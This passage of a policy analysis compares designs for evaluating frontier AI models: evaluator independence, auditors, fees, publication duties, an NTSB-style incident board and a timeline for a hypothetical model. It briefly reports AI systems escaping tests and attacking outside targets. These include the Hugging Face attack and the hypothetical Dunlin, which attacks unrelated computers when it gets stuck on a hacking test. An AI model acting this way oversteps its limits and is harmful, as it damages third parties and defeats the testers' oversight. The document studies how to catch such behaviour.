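Another design choice is whether the evaluator should also write the standard. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants the centre to concentrate on standards. In car safety, NHTSA does both jobs. It crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national standards (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Outsiders can catch NHTSA's mistakes because they can read its results. The case for separation is stronger where the standard is secret, as it is under Executive Order 14409.

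Opponents of separation worry that a new body would take years to build and would compete for the same few experts. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises a similar concern about a bill that relies on a new office but does little to set it up. Using an existing institution would avoid some of the delay.

### Research centres as assessors

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a proposal the Federation of American Scientists published in October 2026, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch an error. The proposal would make two changes.

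The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that contractors run these centres, but the centres depend on federal support and have long-term relationships with their sponsoring agencies. The Federation suggests four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The model is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service before officials authorise it.

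NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. The criteria would be "function-based", meaning based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that the organisation runs a power grid and can install software fixes quickly.

The Federation admits that an extra assessor "adds required time and resources", but calls this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Those are good reasons to expect a quick start, but each review could still take longer, depending on what the centres check. Examining the classified benchmark once, before any model arrives, would delay nobody. If the centres also checked the NSA's decision on each model, every developer would have to wait for them. With a 30-day review window, an assessor who took ten days would either use a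 third of the testing time or push the release back.

The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for income. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. Staff at a centre that often contradicted the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. The proposal would be stronger if the centres also reported disagreements to Congress.

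Publishing the partner criteria is the easier part to defend, because it would not take time from testing or reveal which organisations had access.

Other proposals would put the testing elsewhere. In an earlier paper, the Federation suggested a national AI laboratory at the Commerce Department. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to require testing at the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry, since only about five companies build frontier models.

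### The case for independent auditors

Private auditors can check whether a company followed its own safety rules, or judge whether those rules, or the models themselves, are safe enough. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo both kinds of review. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, a third-party auditor would certify that the company had followed its published framework, and a licensed verification organisation would assess whether the framework was adequate.

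Supporters argue that private firms can hire experts faster than a government agency and update their methods without waiting for a new law. The Commerce Department would license the firms and step in only if a catastrophe were imminent. The idea is also politically popular. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo as saying that large developers and safety advocates both support third-party auditing.

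Auditors, like bond-rating agencies, have a reason to be lenient if the companies they judge also choose and pay them. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would prevent developers from paying for a favorable result, but evaluators could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

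The best evidence on this comes from factories. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the plants then polluted less.

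The same rules could apply to AI, but the market for auditors is much smaller. If only three firms can evaluate a frontier model, random assignment means choosing among three firms that have probably all worked for the developer before. Rechecking is also harder, because an auditor needs access to the same model and a lot of computing power. A government centre could still recheck a few audits each year.

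Audits don't have to delay a launch if they happen once a year, as they will in Illinois. An audit before each release would find problems earlier, but the developer would have to wait for it.

### Fees or public money?

A legislature can fund an evaluator through annual appropriations, or developers can fund it through fees. Appropriations give politicians control over the budget and leave the evaluator exposed to cuts. Fees can grow with the number of models. The best evidence for fees comes from American drug review, where they paid for more reviewers and patients got drugs sooner.

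The fees also gave the industry influence. Congress renews the drug programme every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals with the companies that pay the fees. AI developers that paid similar fees might well ask for a shorter review window in return.

A law can weaken that link by fixing the fee in advance, charging it regardless of test results, and sending it to the treasury or a common fund. New York already makes large developers share the cost of its new office, and Jayapal's proposed authority would be funded by charter fees. Five developers paying $20 million each would provide the $100 million a year that the June draft authorised. That fee would be 4% of revenue for a company at the common $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

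### Fixed publication dates and tiers

A legal duty to publish by a fixed date takes away the discretion that let officials stop CAISI's reports. The date can fall after the model's release, so the duty need not affect the review window. AISI has usually published its first findings on a new model within four weeks without being legally required to, so a 30-day limit looks practical, at least for a short report.

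A fixed deadline can produce a document that is on time but contains little information, as the FDA's summaries of medical AI devices show. The law would therefore have to specify minimum contents, such as the version tested, the length of access, the number of attempts, the main results and anything the developer refused to provide.

Tiered disclosure makes a disclosure duty safer because sensitive details go only to the regulator and vetted experts. The EU's Model Reports and AISI's arrangement for the Mythos 5 transcripts both work roughly this way. However, officials can meet their duty to the regulator and experts while telling the public almost nothing. Setting the public minimum first and letting officials withhold only listed kinds of detail would reduce that risk.

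### Accident investigation as a model

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States, along with major accidents in other kinds of transport. It finds out what happened and recommends changes, but it cannot license an airline, ground a plane or fine anyone. Congress made it independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's regulators.

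The board publishes in stages. A preliminary report, usually released within about a month, gives the known facts but not the cause. The board then adds factual records to a public file. The final report, with the board's analysis, often takes one to two years.

The accident on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shows how the stages work. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off a Boeing 737 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, grounded similar planes the next day. The NTSB's preliminary report, 32 days after the accident, indicated that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. The board did not settle on a cause until June 2025, so airlines and the public had the most urgent fact more than 16 months before the full explanation.

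Other rules help the board get information from companies. Manufacturers and airlines can join an investigation and supply engineers, but they may not publicise its findings without permission. In June 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information because the company had shared unreleased details with reporters. Courts may not use the board's conclusions about cause in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information. In a form of tiered disclosure, the law also bars the board from publishing cockpit recordings but lets it release transcripts later.

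METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack resembled this in some ways, but OpenAI had agreed to let METR in. A permanent AI investigation board would need several things that METR lacked or that aviation takes for granted:

- **A duty to report.** A plane crash is hard to hide, while a model's escape from a test may be visible only to its developer. The reporting threshold would have to be low and cover tests. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it could miss an attack like the one on Hugging Face.
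- **Records that survive.** Planes carry flight recorders. Developers would have to keep the model version, its instructions and a log of its actions. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers can miss a huge mistake unless they look at every step an agent took.
- **Permission to rerun the model.** Investigators would need computing power and the original settings to see whether the behaviour recurs, as AISI did with Mythos 5.
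- **A way to delay dangerous facts.** A preliminary report could reveal a software flaw that nobody has repaired yet. The board could publish the date, the model and the kind of harm first, and describe the flaw after the repair.
- **Faster analysis.** A developer may have replaced a model several times before a two-year investigation ends.
- **Somebody to act on the findings.** The NTSB can do without power partly because an aviation regulator has it. The United States has no such regulator for frontier models.

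This design would disclose a great deal without lengthening any review before release. Its lessons would come only from past failures, so it could complement testing but not replace it. Legal independence also has limits, as President Trump's removal of the NTSB's vice-chair in May 2025 showed.

### How a publication duty failed

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office had a duty to publish, but on 30 July 2026 its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports on how well major weapons performed in tests, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a military access card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check.

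The Pentagon argued that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This argument has some force, because harmless facts can be useful in combination and AI makes them easier to find. But foreign governments had up to 25 years to copy the reports, so the removal probably hindered American readers more than foreign intelligence services. It also covered reports of every age, with no sign that officials had looked for the dangerous passages.

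Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the 1983 law creating the office called for unclassified annual reports and that a 2011 law required agencies to post such reports to Congress online. He called the wording "extraordinarily plain". The Pentagon described the change as moving the reports to a secure network, where defence partners could still read them.

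Public reporting had weakened before the removal. The office's staff had fallen from 126 to 30, and it had lost oversight of 90 programmes. Earlier in the year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had also been unable to release its yearly report on the F-35 fighter because defence officials had labelled it "Controlled Unclassified Information".

AI evaluators could easily face the same argument. Officials could say that a rival might combine years of test scores to find weak points in American models. A law that requires the centre only to "publish its evaluations" would leave room for that argument.

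### What could make a duty hold?

A **redaction log** is a public list of what officials removed, giving the length of each passage, the reason for removing it and the office that decided. The index in the FOIA case over the testing framework was useful because it revealed that the withheld text was only seven pages long. Logs take staff time, and a very detailed one could reveal some of what was removed, though broad categories would usually prevent that. The Pentagon would have found it harder to withdraw 25 years of reports at once if it had been required to list a reason for each passage.

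**Inspectors general** investigate their own agencies and report to both Congress and the agency's head. They can read classified records, so they could check whether a secret test result needed to stay secret, but they can't order the agency to publish it. They are also vulnerable to dismissal. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

A judge can enforce a simple duty more easily than a vague one. In March 2025 the White House budget office took down a website where the law required it to post certain spending decisions within two working days. Protect Democracy and another group sued, and in July a judge ordered the office to restore the site. The government had argued that the information was sensitive, but the law clearly required publication and set a deadline. The same group's FOIA case has gone less well, partly because FOIA lets an agency argue about exemptions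 for each record. Even the website was not back until August, five months after it was taken down, which is a long time when developers release models every few weeks.

**Legislative access.** Committees can ask for secret material and read it in private. Members of both parties requested the technical evaluations behind the June suspension of Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, senators asked which officials decide on releases and whether outside experts can take part (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Letters do not compel an answer, but subpoenas can, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic chairs have promised many investigations. Automatic reports are still more dependable than requests, because a committee's interest may fade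 or follow party lines.

These protections work best together. A law could require the evaluator to send its full report to Congress on the day it publishes the short public version, and let anyone sue if either is late. It could also have a library outside the agency keep a copy of every public report, so that the reports would remain available even if one website were taken down.

### One evaluation under three designs

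In a hypothetical example, a developer finishes a model called Dunlin on day 0 and plans to launch it on day 30. Dunlin has a fault that makes it attack computers unrelated to the test when it gets stuck on a hacking test. Government testers need 20 days to find the fault, and the developer needs 10 days to repair it.

In the two voluntary designs, the developer gives access on day 15. In the published version, the government has promised a report within 30 days of launch. In the compulsory design, the developer must give access on day 0 and may not launch until it has repaired any serious fault and the testers have spent three days checking the repair.

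| Day | Voluntary and secret | Voluntary and published | Compulsory and tiered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the developer has Dunlin | Only the developer has Dunlin | Testers get Dunlin |
| 15 | Testers get Dunlin | Testers get Dunlin | Testing continues |
| 20 | Testing continues | Testing continues | Testers find the fault and tell the developer and the regulator |
| 22 | No change | No change | Vetted security experts get the details |
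| 30 | Dunlin launches with the fault | Dunlin launches with the fault | Developer finishes the repair but can't launch yet |
| 33 | Customers are using Dunlin | Customers are using Dunlin | Dunlin launches, with a short public summary |
| 35 | Testers find the fault and tell the developer | Testers find the fault and tell the developer | Customers are using the repaired model |
| 45 | Developer finishes the repair | Developer finishes the repair | No change |
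| 60 | The public still knows nothing | The government publishes its findings | Public has the summary |
| 63 | No change | Public has the findings | The government publishes a full report without the attack details |

The compulsory design delays Dunlin by three days and spares customers 15 days with a faulty model. Most of this benefit comes from early access. If the developer had voluntarily submitted Dunlin on day 0 under the secret design, it could have repaired the fault by day 30 and launched on time. Publication lets other developers look for the same fault and helps a company attacked between days 30 and 45 find out where the attack came from.

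The result also depends on the testers having enough staff. If they had been too busy to start until day 10, they would have found the fault on day 30, and Dunlin would have launched on day 43, almost two weeks late. If the law had instead let developers launch once 30 days had passed, Dunlin could have gone on sale the day the testers found the fault.

| Design choice | Expected effect on review time | Expected effect on disclosure | Strength of evidence |
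|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory access | Earlier and more predictable testing; delays a release if the law also requires a finished review | More for the government; none for the public on its own | Weak: gaps in voluntary testing, but no comparison of the two systems |
| Default when a deadline passes | Allowing release limits the wait; barring it can create a queue | Hurried reviews may leave less time for consultation and warnings | Strong that deadlines change timing, moderate that they affect safety; all from drugs |
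| Publication by a fixed date | Little, if the report is due after release | Earlier and harder to stop, but possibly thin | Moderate: medical device summaries, AISI's reports and one court case |
| Tiered disclosure | Little, apart from the work of sorting details | More for experts; the public may get less without a minimum | Weak: British and EU practice, with no measured results |
| Separate evaluator | Slower while a new body is being built; unclear afterwards | Fewer political reasons to withhold findings | Weak to moderate: the halt at CAISI and the record of accident investigation |
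| Fees instead of appropriations | Shorter, if the money pays for more testers | None directly | Moderate to strong for drugs; untested for frontier models |
| Independent auditors | None for yearly audits; some for audits before release | More, if the law requires publication | Strong for one experiment on pollution; weak for frontier models |
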